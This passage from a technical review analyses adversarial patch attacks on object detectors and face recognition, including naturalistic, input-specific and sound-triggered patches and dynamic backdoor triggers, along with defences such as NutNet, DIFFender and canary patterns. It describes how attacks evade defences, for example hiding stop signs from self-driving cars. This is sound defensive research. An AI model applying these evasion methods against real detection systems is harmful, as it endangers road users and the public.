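Zheng and colleagues tested five defences, including SAC and Jedi, with adaptive attacks from the defences' own developers, and designed new adaptive attacks for the others. Against Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, they trained patches to lower the defence's output as well as the detector's. Against LGS, they made the patch smoother.

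SAC was easy to defeat, although it had lost only one point in its developers' main adaptive test. NutNet was more vulnerable than DIFFender, whose random noise makes it harder for an attacker to calculate how to change the patch. Jedi and Z-Mask held up relatively well, as they had in their developers' tests.

The attack on PAD hardly changed its AP, but the attack was indirect. PAD uses the segmentation model SAM in a way that gives an attacker no usable gradients, so the researchers only made the patch resemble its surroundings. An attack that replaced SAM with a smooth approximation might lower the AP more.

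The remaining two defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified, meaning they come with a proof that certain attacks cannot succeed if the patches stay within stated limits, such as a maximum size or number. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared them in a restricted test, using patches from T-SEA, a method designed to make patches that work on many detectors. The table shows person AP on YOLOv3.

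| Defence | One patch | Two patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 29.83 |
| DetectorGuard | 68.50 | 68.32 |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16 | 68.91 |
| PAD | 86.57 | 80.24 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 |

The certified defences lost almost nothing when a second patch appeared, but they started almost 20 points behind. ObjectSeeker tries many possible patch positions, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. AP under a single known attack also doesn't measure the certified defences' main advantage, a proof meant to cover better attacks that nobody has invented yet.

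### Naturalistic patches in the benchmark

Zheng and colleagues compared a dog patch made using Hu and colleagues' GAN method and a Pomeranian patch made using Lin and colleagues' diffusion method with three kinds of conventional patch. These were T-SEA's, Thys and colleagues', and those from TC-EGA, which makes textures for clothing. For six defences, they also computed the IoU between the predicted and true patch areas, pooled over all pictures and given here as a percentage.

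| Defence | T-SEA | TC-EGA | Thys and colleagues | GAN dog | Diffusion dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.22 | 31.84 | 20.92 | 0.07 | 1.32 |
| Ad-YOLO | 22.39 | 35.90 | 17.85 | 4.61 | 1.84 |
| NAPGuard | 77.18 | 49.23 | 65.18 | 10.59 | 35.01 |
| PAD | 23.88 | 21.38 | 21.35 | 25.45 | 18.60 |
| DIFFender | 8.40 | 11.87 | 8.34 | 13.80 | 7.74 |
| NutNet | 18.05 | 43.79 | 20.80 | 38.86 | 13.04 |

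In this test, a natural look hurt the three detectors that had trained on examples of patches. SAC could not locate the GAN dog at all and hardly did better on the other one, and Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard also got much worse. The other three detectors had not trained on such examples, and they located the GAN dog better than they located T-SEA's patches.

Person AP gives a different impression.

| Defence | T-SEA | TC-EGA | Thys and colleagues | GAN dog | Diffusion dog |
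|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.57 | 44.41 | 33.89 | 73.48 | 71.23 |
| SAC | 48.79 | 58.75 | 52.37 | 73.47 | 71.42 |
| Ad-YOLO | 56.30 | 64.32 | 57.34 | 75.48 | 72.16 |
| NAPGuard | 79.21 | 68.20 | 74.36 | 81.26 | 74.01 |
| PAD | 73.55 | 72.78 | 68.36 | 83.15 | 84.59 |
| DIFFender | 47.58 | 59.98 | 51.59 | 67.51 | 72.08 |
| NutNet | 68.03 | 80.16 | 72.32 | 80.50 | 81.32 |

The GAN dog was much harder for SAC to find than T-SEA's patch, but it hid far fewer people. Without a defence, the detectors' AP was 73.48 when people wore the dog and 36.57 when they wore T-SEA's patch.

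Comparing each of the two dogs with each of the three conventional patches under six defences gives 36 comparisons. AP after defence was higher with the dog in 34 of them. Both exceptions were under NAPGuard, where the diffusion dog left a lower AP than T-SEA's patch or Thys and colleagues' patch. An attacker choosing among these five patches solely to hide people would almost always do better with a conventional one.

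Zheng and colleagues conclude from the small improvements in AP that the dogs evade most defences. NAPGuard, for example, gained 42.64 points against T-SEA but only 7.78 against the GAN dog. However, the possible gain depends on how much AP the patch removed. AP on clean pictures was 92.70, and T-SEA's patch lowered it by about 56 points and the dog by about 19. Even a perfect defence could therefore have gained only about 19 points against the dog, and probably less, because covering the patch leaves part of the person hidden.

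The share of the loss that each defence recovered is a fairer measure.

| Defence | T-SEA | GAN dog | Diffusion dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| Ad-YOLO | 35% | 10% | 4% |
| NAPGuard | 76% | 40% | 13% |
| PAD | 66% | 50% | 62% |
| NutNet | 56% | 37% | 47% |

On this measure, the dogs are still harder to defend against, but the difference is small for PAD and moderate for NutNet. It is large for the three trained detectors, which agrees with the mask scores. DIFFender lowered AP on the GAN dog by about 6 points, about as much as it did on clean pictures.

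The undefended AP of 30.74 in the benchmark's overall ranking cannot serve as the baseline here, because the five attacks above average about 52 without a defence. Even if the other three main hiding attacks had reduced AP to zero, the average over all eight would be about 32. The 30.74 must therefore come from a different mix of patches or detectors, and the overall improvement from 30.74 to about 76 probably overstates how much the best defences helped.

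The benchmark's dog patches also seem unusually weak. Average AP was about 21 with Lin and colleagues' patches, on the nine detectors they were made for, and 71 with the benchmark's version. In Hu and colleagues' tests, AP was between 62 and 74 with plain grey squares. The scores are not directly comparable, because Lin's and Hu's teams both counted a detector's clean output as 100, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason. Smaller patches or less thorough optimisation could have caused it.

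The benchmark may therefore underestimate how effective a well-made naturalistic patch can be. Lin and colleagues' test of SAC is more worrying, because their patch cut YOLOv2's AP to 11.62 and SAC recovered none of the loss. PAD and NutNet need to be tested against naturalistic patches of that strength.

### Fine detail or unfamiliar data

Wu and colleagues had attributed the difficulty of detecting naturalistic patches to their fine detail, which resembles the surroundings. Zheng and colleagues think these patches are hard to detect because they differ from the ones used to build a defence.

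They first compared frequencies. High frequencies in a picture are rapid changes from pixel to pixel, as in fur or noise, and low frequencies are gradual changes, as in a shadow across a wall. Histograms of the two dogs and the three conventional patches differed little at high frequencies, which counts against a simple version of Wu and colleagues' theory. But a histogram measures the strength of fine detail, not its arrangement, so two patches could have the same histogram even if one blends into a shirt much better than the other.

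Next, they computed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how different two sets of pictures are. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features. With μ₁ and μ₂ for the mean features of the two sets, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ for the covariance matrices, which record how the features vary together,

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If one set has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, the FID is 3² + 2² = 13. Two sets with the same means and covariances have an FID of 0.

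For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the three conventional kinds were 57 to 75 apart, while the dogs were 149 to 173 away from them. The dogs would therefore be unlike the training data of a patch detector trained on conventional patches. The pattern was similar but weaker for Deformable DETR, an object detector that uses a transformer. There, the conventional kinds were 61 to 97 apart, and the dogs were 107 to 137 away from them.

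YOLOv2 was an exception, and it provides the best evidence for the theory. For that detector, the TC-EGA patch was 142 and 163 away from the other two conventional patches, further than the GAN dog was. NAPGuard's AP against the TC-EGA patch was only 47.48, compared with 72.87 for T-SEA's patch and 55.92 for the diffusion dog. The TC-EGA patch doesn't look like a photograph, but being unusual seems to have made it harder to detect.

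With Faster R-CNN, the dog patches were farther from the clean samples by FID (about 156 and 159) than the conventional patches were (91 to 127). FID therefore does not support the idea that the dogs escape detection by resembling clean pictures. The scores are also a narrow basis for a general claim about naturalistic patches, since the benchmark has only one dog of each kind per detector.

NAPGuard's results fit either theory. It located both dogs better than SAC or Ad-YOLO did. This may be because of how it handles fine detail, or because it was trained on more pictures of this kind, since most of the patches in its training set were naturalistic.

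### Retraining on more varied patches

If unfamiliarity is the problem, more varied training data should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained three detectors on APDE, leaving out two kinds of clothing patch, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, to test the detectors on patches they had not seen. The table shows person AP before and after retraining.

| Patch | In the new training data | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
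|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN dog | yes | 70.03 → 76.86 | 72.94 → 78.52 | 78.96 → 85.42 |
| Diffusion dog | yes | 68.50 → 76.48 | 69.26 → 76.83 | 71.37 → 85.71 |
| AdvCloak | no | 4.17 → 71.29 | 18.29 → 22.36 | 52.21 → 73.16 |
| AdvTshirt | no | 34.27 → 64.47 | 8.19 → 37.53 | 50.21 → 70.89 |

Zheng and colleagues used the same clothing patch, AdvCloak, to test retraining on GAP. With APDE, SAC gained 67 points on AdvCloak but Ad-YOLO gained only four, so varied data does not help every detector equally. AP rose by an average of 15.09 points across seven kinds of patch and the three detectors. Without SAC's result on AdvCloak, the average would be about 12.5.

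The retraining supports the view that trained detectors fail on unfamiliar patches, but it doesn't show that they can learn to find naturalistic patches in general. The retrained detectors were trained on patches from both dog methods, and the two patches left out of the training are not naturalistic. A better test would be to train detectors on dog and flower patches, then test them on a naturalistic patch that looks like something else.

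Doan and colleagues expect a defence trained on adversarial flowers to fail against a different kind of natural object. An attacker using a diffusion model only has to change the prompt to switch objects. Lin and colleagues also made patches that looked like a cat, a car and a cartoon princess.

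## Changing the pattern from one input to the next

An attacker who can get a new patch by changing a prompt doesn't need to use the same patch twice, so a defender who looks for repeated patterns would have nothing to match. Attackers can vary their patches in two ways, and each weakens different defences.

An attacker can vary the pattern by keeping a stock of universal patches and using a different one each time, though each patch will still have its effect on almost any other image. The attacker can instead make an input-specific patch for each scene. Such a patch may have no effect on other images, but the attacker has to make a new one for every scene.

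| Detection method | Stock of universal patches | Input-specific patches |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the pattern | Fails unless a patch recurs | Fails across scenes, works across frames of one scene |
| Transplant test | Unaffected in principle | Weakened, sometimes badly |
| Internal activity | Little affected | Little affected |
| Image statistics | Little affected if textures stay busy | Little affected if textures stay busy |
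| Trained patch detector | Weakened if patches differ from the training examples | Weakened if patches differ from the training examples |

The transplant test needs only one picture of a patch, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker has used that patch before. However, input-specific patches can evade the test, as the eyeglasses made by Li and colleagues did. The lower three rows are nearly the same for both strategies because the methods in them don't depend on a patch working on other pictures. For example, SpaNN and LGS did well on patches made separately for each picture, and SAC was trained on such patches.

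Matching can still work against a stock if the stock is small. If the attacker picks at random from K patches, the chance that at least two of n attacks use the same patch is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (n − 1)/K)

If an attacker picks at random from ten patches, the chance that the defender sees the same patch twice is 70% after five attacks. With 1,000 patches, it passes 50% at the 38th attack. This assumes that the defender collects pictures of all the attacks and can recognise the same patch in different light. An attacker who uses each patch only once avoids the problem, but has to print a new one every time.

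### Eyeglass frames from a generator

In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) built a generator that can supply such a stock, in this case of eyeglass-frame patterns that fool face recognition. Unlike Hu and colleagues, who left their generator unchanged, they trained theirs to produce patterns that both resemble real frames and mislead the recognition network. Different random inputs give different frames.

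The team made the frames for particular wearers. In digital tests on four networks, the frames always prevented the network from recognising the wearer, which the team calls dodging. They made the network mistake the wearer for a chosen person in 88% to 100% of attempts.

They trained universal frames on photographs of up to 100 people and tested them on photographs of other people. Ten frames were enough for 92% of the other people to dodge one network and 94% to dodge another. These rates overstate how well a single frame picked at random would work, because the team counted a person as a success if any of the ten frames worked, and had chosen the ten from a larger set by their results on the test photographs.

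Making a frame work for many people also made it look less real. When the team trained one generator on a large group, the generator began to produce conspicuous patterns, so they divided the group into clusters of ten similar faces and trained a generator for each. In a survey, 301 people judged universal frames to be real designs 38% of the time, compared with 52% for frames made to let one person dodge recognition and 61% for real designs.

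A generator may also produce less variety than its name suggests. Sharif and colleagues sampled 48 frames from each generator for their physical tests, and judged by eye that these covered most of the patterns it could produce. If they were right, a defender who obtained a few dozen frames from one generator would have seen most of its patterns.

The team also trained a detector on the recognition network's internal activity, using attacked and clean photographs of 170 people. The detector made no errors on 20 new people. They then trained generators to fool the detector as well. Dodging still always worked, and impersonation worked in 100% of attempts on a small network and 90% on a larger one. The share of frames that people took for real fell from 49% to 43%. The detector did poorly because the generators were optimised against it, which an attacker could also do with a single pattern.

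As Sharif and colleagues point out, a defender can also use a generator, to produce labelled examples for training.

### Training SAC on 1,000 patches

Lin and colleagues tried this in an appendix to *Diffusion to Confusion*. They generated 1,000 patches with their diffusion method and pasted one at random onto each of 10,000 COCO pictures, apparently to make a training set. They then fine-tuned SAC, the trained patch detector that had given no protection against their main patch. The table shows YOLOv2's AP for two patches made with different versions of the method.

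| Patch | No defence | Original SAC | Fine-tuned SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 11.62 | 11.62 | 29.19 |
| Memory-saving version | 8.56 | 10.14 | 29.91 |

Fine-tuning SAC more than doubled AP, so Lin and colleagues understate its effect when they say that the attack became only slightly weaker. They also say that their patches are still robust against SAC, and most of the damage did remain. AP on clean pictures is 100 in this test, and the fine-tuned SAC recovered 20% of the lost AP for one patch and 23% for the other. The original SAC had recovered about the same share against Thys and colleagues' conventional patch, so fine-tuning seems to have removed the diffusion patches' advantage over conventional ones without fixing SAC's general weakness.

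The 1,000 patches in this experiment seem to have been used only in training, and each row of the table appears to describe a single patch. The experiment therefore measures how much varied training examples help a detector, much as Zheng and colleagues' retraining on APDE did. It doesn't test an attacker who keeps switching patches, which would require comparing the detector's results on one patch used 1,000 times with its results on 1,000 patches used once each.

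Making a large stock of patches does not take very long. With the fastest version of the method, one graphics card can optimise a patch in 14 minutes, compared with eight and a half hours for the standard approach. At 14 minutes each, 1,000 patches would take about ten days. A defender who knows which method the attacker uses can make training examples just as quickly.

### A patch for every picture

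*Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (Li and Ji, 2021) trained a generator that takes a picture and returns both a pattern and a location for it in that picture. The method, GDPA, usually fooled classifiers more often than two earlier attacks that optimise a patch step by step. It also processed 470 face photographs in 2.76 seconds, compared with 108 seconds for a standard attack.

To test whether the choice of location matters, Li and Ji compared GDPA with a version that places its patches at random. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, counting any wrong answer as a success.

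| Patch's share of the picture | Faces, random location | Faces, chosen location | ImageNet, random location | ImageNet, chosen location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35.4 | 46.3 | 91.6 | 96.3 |
| 2% | 58.8 | 76.4 | 93.5 | 96.9 |
| 5% | 82.7 | 88.4 | 98.1 | 99.7 |
| 10% | 96.5 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

A well-chosen location clearly helps small patches. But this comparison does not measure the benefit of changing the pattern, because the two versions differ only in location. The comparison with earlier attacks does not isolate that benefit either, because those attacks differ from GDPA in several ways. Measuring it would require keeping GDPA's way of choosing locations while using the same pattern on every picture.

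Patches made for different pictures can also look alike. On faces, GDPA generated patterns that resembled eyes, noses and mouths, and placed them close to the real ones. Its training objective rewards only wrong answers, so it doesn't require the patterns to differ.

Li and Ji also used GDPA to train classifiers that resist patches but don't report them. The generator and the classifier improved against each other during training. On faces with adversarial eyeglasses, the strongest version of the attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.0%, while the retrained network's accuracy stayed at 94.9%. On ImageNet, retraining raised accuracy under patches covering 5% of the picture from 0.1% to 53.2%, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 76.6% to 62.2%.

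### The same problem in backdoor attacks

In early backdoor attacks, the attacker trained the network to respond to the same trigger on every picture, and defenders took advantage of this. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign all clean pictures to a given class, and flags a possible backdoor if one class needs an unusually small pattern. STRIP overlays other pictures on a suspicious one and flags a possible trigger if the network's answer stays the same.

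*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) introduced a network that turns random noise into triggers, which the attacker puts at random locations. The triggers do not depend on the picture, so they correspond to a stock of universal patches. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) used Grad-CAM to examine pictures containing such triggers and found that the triggers were easy to spot in the heat maps.

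Nguyen and Tran's own attack makes a trigger for each picture and has to meet two conditions:

‖g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)‖ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ > ε

f(B(xᵢ, g(xⱼ))) = yᵢ, for i ≠ j

Here g(x) is the trigger for picture x, B pastes a trigger into a picture, f is the classifier, yᵢ is the correct label of picture xᵢ, and ε is a positive constant. The first condition, diversity, requires different pictures to get different triggers. The second, non-reusability, requires a trigger made for one picture to fail a transplant test, meaning that the classifier still labels another picture correctly when the trigger is pasted into it.

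On three datasets of small images, the triggers worked more than 99% of the time on the images they were made for. When the researchers pasted a trigger made for one image into another, the classifier still gave the right answer 88% to 97% of the time. Neural Cleanse and STRIP missed the attack. Grad-CAM's heatmap spread across the whole image, probably because the network has to compare the trigger with the rest of the image.

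The most useful result for the argument about variety comes from removing the conditions one at a time, on the CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Diversity required | Non-reusability required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Attack works and Neural Cleanse misses it |
| Yes | No | Attack works but Neural Cleanse detects it |
| No | Yes | Network fails to learn, with accuracy stuck at 10% |
| No | No | Ordinary backdoor with one trigger |

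With only the diversity condition, Neural Cleanse gave the network an anomaly index of 9.43, where anything above 2 suggests a backdoor. The triggers looked different from picture to picture, but almost any of them worked on any picture, so Neural Cleanse could find a small pattern with the same effect. The diversity condition was still necessary, because without it the generator produced the same trigger for every picture.

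Variety may not explain all of the attack's success against defences. Nguyen and Tran also defeated Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean pictures, and a method that repairs a suspicious network with a small set of clean examples, though neither defence assumes a single trigger. All the defences they tested also predated the attack, so none was designed to counter it. Two years later, *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) still described triggers made for each input as harder to detect or mitigate than universal ones, and used them for that reason.

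An attacker with a printed patch is in a weaker position than a backdoor attacker, who controls the training and can teach the network to ignore a trigger in the wrong picture. The patch attacker has to take the network as it is, and Li and colleagues found that patches optimised for a single image often happen to work on others. The attacker could add a penalty for working on other pictures, but that might also weaken the patch on the intended one.

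### A patch that works only when triggered

*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to limit a patch's effect, without changing its pattern. An ordinary patch beside a road affects every self-driving car that passes, so an operator could send a pilot car along the route with a defence such as SentiNet, find the patch and have it removed before other cars arrive. The patch in *TPatch* is harmless in normal conditions and becomes adversarial only when the camera's picture has a particular blur. The attacker causes the blur with sound that disturbs the camera's image stabilisation, and can aim the sound at one car.

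Tests of the patch used a small self-driving vehicle on closed roads, at up to 15 km/h. When the attacker had full knowledge of the object detector, the triggered patch hid a stop sign in all of the 150 consecutive frames where it worked best. In a second attack, it made the detector report a nonexistent stop sign in 86.4% of the best 150 consecutive frames. Choosing the best frames makes the attacks look stronger, though long runs of errors are the kind that would affect a car's driving. Blur without the patch hid the sign in only 3.3% of frames. Ordinary driving triggered the patch by accident about 1% of the time.

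A pilot car would probably miss the patch without its trigger. SentiNet was inaccurate on the untriggered patch. Zhu and colleagues also tested two saliency methods, giving them the attacker's target class as an advantage. Both were excellent at finding ordinary adversarial patches, but neither ever fully covered the untriggered one. They did even worse on it than on a patch of random pixels.

The car under attack is better placed to detect the patch. Zhu and colleagues accept that a triggered patch behaves like any other adversarial patch, so similar methods could detect it. They designed it to work in changing scenes, so a transplant test on the blurred picture should have a good chance of working. The defence would have to finish within the few seconds the attack lasts, and SentiNet may be too slow.

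A pilot car could also blur its pictures in many ways and repeat its tests on each, but every extra version would take time and could raise a false alarm. Comparing the roadside with older photographs would avoid the problem, because the printed patch is visible whether or not anyone has triggered it.

### The cost to a physical attacker

Changing the pattern is much easier on a computer than on paper, because each new pattern has to still work once printed, and some do not. Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames for three of their own team members. Dodging worked in 97% of video frames on average. Impersonation was harder, and the team had to try one to four targets before it worked, mainly because some patterns relied on extreme colours that the printer couldn't reproduce. Even the successful attempts worked in only 68% of video frames on average. *Invisible Mask* (2018) criticises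 eyeglass attacks because the attacker has to make a new pair for each target, and proposes a wearable infrared device that can be reused for different targets.

An attacker must also know the scene well to fit a patch to it. Sharif and colleagues trained each generator for the physical attack on 45 photographs of the wearer, taken at a fixed distance from the camera in the room where they later ran the test. Against one type of network, turning the head 10 degrees away from the camera roughly halved the odds of success. For one wearer, dodging in changing light had an average success rate of 88% when the training allowed for such changes and 40% when it did not.

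GDPA's approach is even harder to use in the physical world, because it needs the picture before it can make the patch. By the time a passing car has taken the picture, it is too late to print one. An attacker who can't predict the scene has to optimise the patch for many possible scenes. The patch is then more likely to affect other images again, which is what the transplant test detects.

Different views of one object are less of a problem for the attacker, as Li and colleagues showed with their glasses. Input-specific attacks are therefore most plausible where the attacker controls the main object in the picture, such as their own face at an entrance. They are less plausible on a road, where traffic, weather and the cars' cameras all vary.

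Even a patch made for one place stays the same while a camera films it. In Zhu and colleagues' driving tests, a car approaching the patch for about ten seconds recorded around 300 frames of it. The defender can track the patch through these frames and test the clearest view, but repetition within one scene is only weak evidence of an attack.

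## Detection that does not depend on a shared pattern

An attacker who makes a new patch for every scene, or disguises it as a picture of a dog, still has to make the model give a wrong answer. A defender can therefore ignore what the patch looks like and check whether the model's answers about one picture are consistent. The defender can also check whether each part of the picture looks like clean data. Neither check needs a second picture of the patch, but both rely on other assumptions about the attack.

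### Growing a region around a person

Liang and colleagues developed a consistency check after many of their modified patches evaded their own signature filter. YOLO can often recognise a person from part of the body, so showing it more of the same person shouldn't stop it from detecting them. With a hiding patch, however, YOLO finds the person in a crop that leaves out most of the patch but misses them when the crop includes enough of it.

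The test divides the picture into 19 by 19 blocks and starts from the block with the highest "person" probability. It enlarges this region step by step and runs YOLO on it each time. Until YOLO detects a person, the region grows up, down, left or right, whichever direction has the highest total "person" probability. After that, it grows towards high entropy to reach the patch quickly. Unlike Jedi's entropy, this version counts each pixel's value together with the average of its neighbours, so it depends partly on how the pixels are arranged. If YOLO detects a person in one region and nobody in the next, the test raises an alarm and returns the last box YOLO found. In a picture of several people, it raises an alarm when YOLO's count of people falls.

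Entropy only guides how the region grows. A plain or naturalistic patch might delay detection, but the region keeps growing until it fills the picture, so it should eventually reach the patch.

The test caught 48 of 50 pictures with ordinary patches made with Thys and colleagues' method, and 47 of 50 with patches modified to evade the signature filter. It raised no false alarms on 100 clean pictures. Liang and colleagues then tried it, without changing any settings, on 20 pictures of people in adversarial T-shirts, an attack developed by another team, and it caught all 20.

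These samples are small, so a test with no false alarms on 100 pictures could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 3%, and one that catches 20 out of 20 T-shirts could miss up to 14% of such T-shirts (95% confidence bounds). The test also takes about 1.5 seconds per picture, far longer than the signature filter. Liang and colleagues suggest checking only a sample of frames, or testing several regions in parallel.

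The test assumes that the patch leaves enough of the person uncovered for YOLO to recognise them. Liang and colleagues consider this assumption safe because a patch over the face or most of the body would look strange. They rejected a faster check, which compares the number of faces with the number of people, because an attacker could wear the patch on their back and turn away from the camera.

The test also works only if it detects the person before the region includes much of the patch. An attacker could try to make the patch the most person-like part of the picture, so that the region starts there and never contains the person without the patch. Ordinary patches already score highly for "person" on a Grad-CAM map, and the test still caught nearly all of them, so this attack may be difficult. But no patch in these experiments was optimised against region growing.

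The same idea could reveal wrong labels. Liang and colleagues show an example where the detector reports a person in part of the picture but a dog in the whole, though they give no success rate for such attacks.

### Inserting test patterns

Region growing runs the detector many times. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs only two or three runs. It adds a small pattern of its own to the picture and checks whether the detector responds to that pattern as expected. The team behind it includes all three developers of the region-growing test.

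One kind of pattern, the canary, shows an object that surveillance cameras rarely record, such as a zebra. The defender adjusts its pixels to minimise

canary loss = 2 × L(clean) − L(attacked)

where L is the detector's error in finding the zebra. The detector should therefore find the zebra in a clean picture but miss it near an adversarial patch. The factor of 2 keeps the canary from becoming so fragile that it disappears in clean pictures too.

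The other kind, the woodpecker, starts as random noise, and the defender trains it to make the detector find the hidden person again. Blank, black, grey and noisy squares did not have this effect in Feng and colleagues' example. The woodpecker could also work without touching the patch, so it doesn't work simply by covering it.

The system has to put these patterns near a person the detector has missed. Like APEX, it relies on the low-scoring boxes that a hidden person usually leaves in the detector's output. YOLOv8, for example, reports boxes with a class score of at least 0.25, so the system puts a pattern in or beside each box that scores between 0.05 and 0.25. It raises an alarm if the detector misses a canary or finds a new person. If no box scores in that range, the system treats the picture as clean.

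Feng and colleagues trained each detector's patterns on 16 to 120 attacked pictures, all made with one attack method, and tested them on pictures made with that method and with others. They report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Defence | F1, attack used in training | F1, other attacks | False alarms on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
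| Canary and woodpecker | 0.961 | 0.947 | 5.5% |
| Canary | 0.953 | 0.926 | 4.9% |
| Woodpecker | 0.895 | 0.873 | 1.4% |
| ObjectSeeker | 0.814 | 0.716 | 28.2% |
| SAC | 0.828 | 0.037 | 0.4% |

Feng and colleagues retrained SAC on the same attack methods, but it almost never recognised patches made by other methods. The canary and woodpecker lost very little performance on such patches. Their F1 on naturalistic patches from Hu and colleagues' method ranged from 0.864 to 0.998, depending on the detector and the pictures. Feng and colleagues' explanation is that patches may disturb the detector in similar ways even when they look different.

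The combination also had a perfect F1 on 100 input-specific patches, each optimised for a single picture. This is direct evidence against the claim that changing the patch from scene to scene defeats detection. However, the patches were made with Thys and colleagues' method, which Feng and colleagues had also used to train the test patterns for that detector.

The system takes about 0.1 seconds per picture. Its weakness is its false alarm rate of 5.5%, slightly worse than SentiNet's 4.64%. The woodpecker alone has a much lower rate but misses more attacks.

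### Attacks on fixed and random test patterns

An attacker who knows the test pattern can train a patch to hide the person without disturbing the canary, or to keep the person hidden despite the woodpecker. Feng and colleagues tried this on YOLOv8 by making an adaptive patch for each of 488 pictures.

| Test pattern | Patches that got past it | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Giraffe canary, always on the left | 338 | 381 hours |
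| Giraffe, elephant or zebra canary, on a random side | 0 | 906 hours |
| Woodpecker, always on the left | 228 | 333 hours |
| Woodpecker, on a random side | 0 | 434 hours |

A fixed pattern therefore gives little protection against an informed attacker. Another defence, which puts a fixed frame around the picture, failed on 357 of the 488. No patch succeeded against random patterns, and neither did any of 200 naturalistic patches in a further test.

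The zeros may make the defence look stronger than it is. Feng and colleagues describe success as getting past every pattern the defender might choose, but an attacker can benefit from getting past only some of them. A patch that defeats the woodpecker on the left but not on the right would escape detection half the time. Choosing at random helps more on video, where the defender can choose again for each frame. If nothing else changed, that patch would escape detection for ten frames in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts.

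It is also surprising that allowing the woodpecker just one other position reduced the successes from 228 to none. Perhaps no patch can defeat both positions, or perhaps the optimisation was not good enough to find one.

The attacker's other option is to remove the weak boxes, so that the system never inserts a pattern. Feng and colleagues tried this on 40 pictures, enlarging the patch until it worked. The average patch grew from 22% of the person's area to 105%, which would hide the person even if the patch were blank.

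The method thus assumes that a practical patch leaves a faint trace of its target. It also needs some attacked examples and works best with patterns made for each kind of object. A canary trained for people, for instance, had an F1 of 0.786 when used to protect bicycles, compared with 0.920 for one trained for bicycles.

### Reconstructing blocks with NutNet

A defender can avoid attacked examples altogether by learning only what clean pictures look like. NutNet does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. For a block b of the picture, the reconstruction error is

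e = ‖b − D(E(b))‖²

where E compresses the block and D reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on clean pictures should reconstruct familiar textures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so NutNet treats blocks with large errors as part of a patch and masks them.

NutNet is fast and came first in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. But it relies on the assumptions that patches are unfamiliar and that unfamiliar blocks are patches, and both can fail. In *False Positives Matter*, Jing, Wang and colleagues tested it on pedestrians wearing a flower-like patch. NutNet covered at least half of the patch in 85% of cases, but in 99.65% of the pictures it also marked noticeable areas outside the patches, including faces and shop windows. It found only 8% of another patch, P1.

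These errors can do more harm than the attack. With the flower patch, NutNet lowered the AP of the object detector DETR from 90.8 to 77.8. Jing and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, and different settings might explain some of the gap between their results and the benchmark's. Still, their results point to a real problem with AP, which can stay high while a defence erases parts of the picture that matter to someone watching the video.

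### Adding noise and removing it with DIFFender

A diffusion model can also model clean pictures. In *DIFFender*, Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) first tried adding noise to the whole picture and letting the model remove it. A little noise left the patch in place, and enough noise to remove the patch also removed much of the scene.

At a medium level of noise, the model restored most of the scene but had trouble with the patch, and its attempts differed most from each other there. DIFFender uses these differences to find the patch:

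M = threshold( (1/m) Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ) )

Here aᵢ is a restoration guided by a text prompt such as "adversarial", and bᵢ is one with an empty prompt. DIFFender averages the difference over m = 3 attempts, each made in a single step to save time. It smooths and slightly enlarges the resulting mask M, then uses the same diffusion model to fill the masked area from its surroundings. This last stage takes longer but runs only if DIFFender has found a patch.

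Kang and colleagues replaced the words in the prompts with numbers tuned on eight attacked pictures, all made with Brown and colleagues' method. The table shows the percentage of 512 ImageNet pictures that Inception-V3 classified correctly. The attacker knew about each defence.

| Attack | No defence | SAC | Jedi | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 92.8 | 92.2 | 91.4 |
| Brown and colleagues' | 0.0 | 84.2 | 67.6 | 88.3 |
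| Karmon and colleagues' | 8.2 | 65.2 | 20.3 | 71.9 |
| GDPA | 64.8 | 68.0 | 74.6 | 75.0 |
| Ordinary stickers in chosen positions | 39.8 | 41.0 | 47.7 | 53.5 |

DIFFender had the highest accuracy against all four attacks. Its accuracy against Brown and colleagues' attack fell to 77.9% when the prompts were the plain words "adversarial" and "clean" instead of tuned prompts.

The last row is the most relevant to naturalistic attacks. The attacker chooses where to put an ordinary sticker, such as a cartoon, without changing its pattern. DIFFender recovered only 23% of the accuracy that this attack removed. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, suggest that a meaningful sticker should stand out to the model if it is in an inappropriate place, but these results support that claim only weakly. They also extend DIFFender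 to infrared cameras, whose images have fainter textures, by adding an infrared prompt and tuning for edges and uneven temperatures.

The adaptive attacks may also have been too weak. When Kang and colleagues used Swin-S, a transformer, accuracy under Brown and colleagues' attack was 94.5%, slightly higher than the 93.8% on clean pictures. The attacker had only 100 steps and had to estimate gradients through a random process, and a longer attack might do better.

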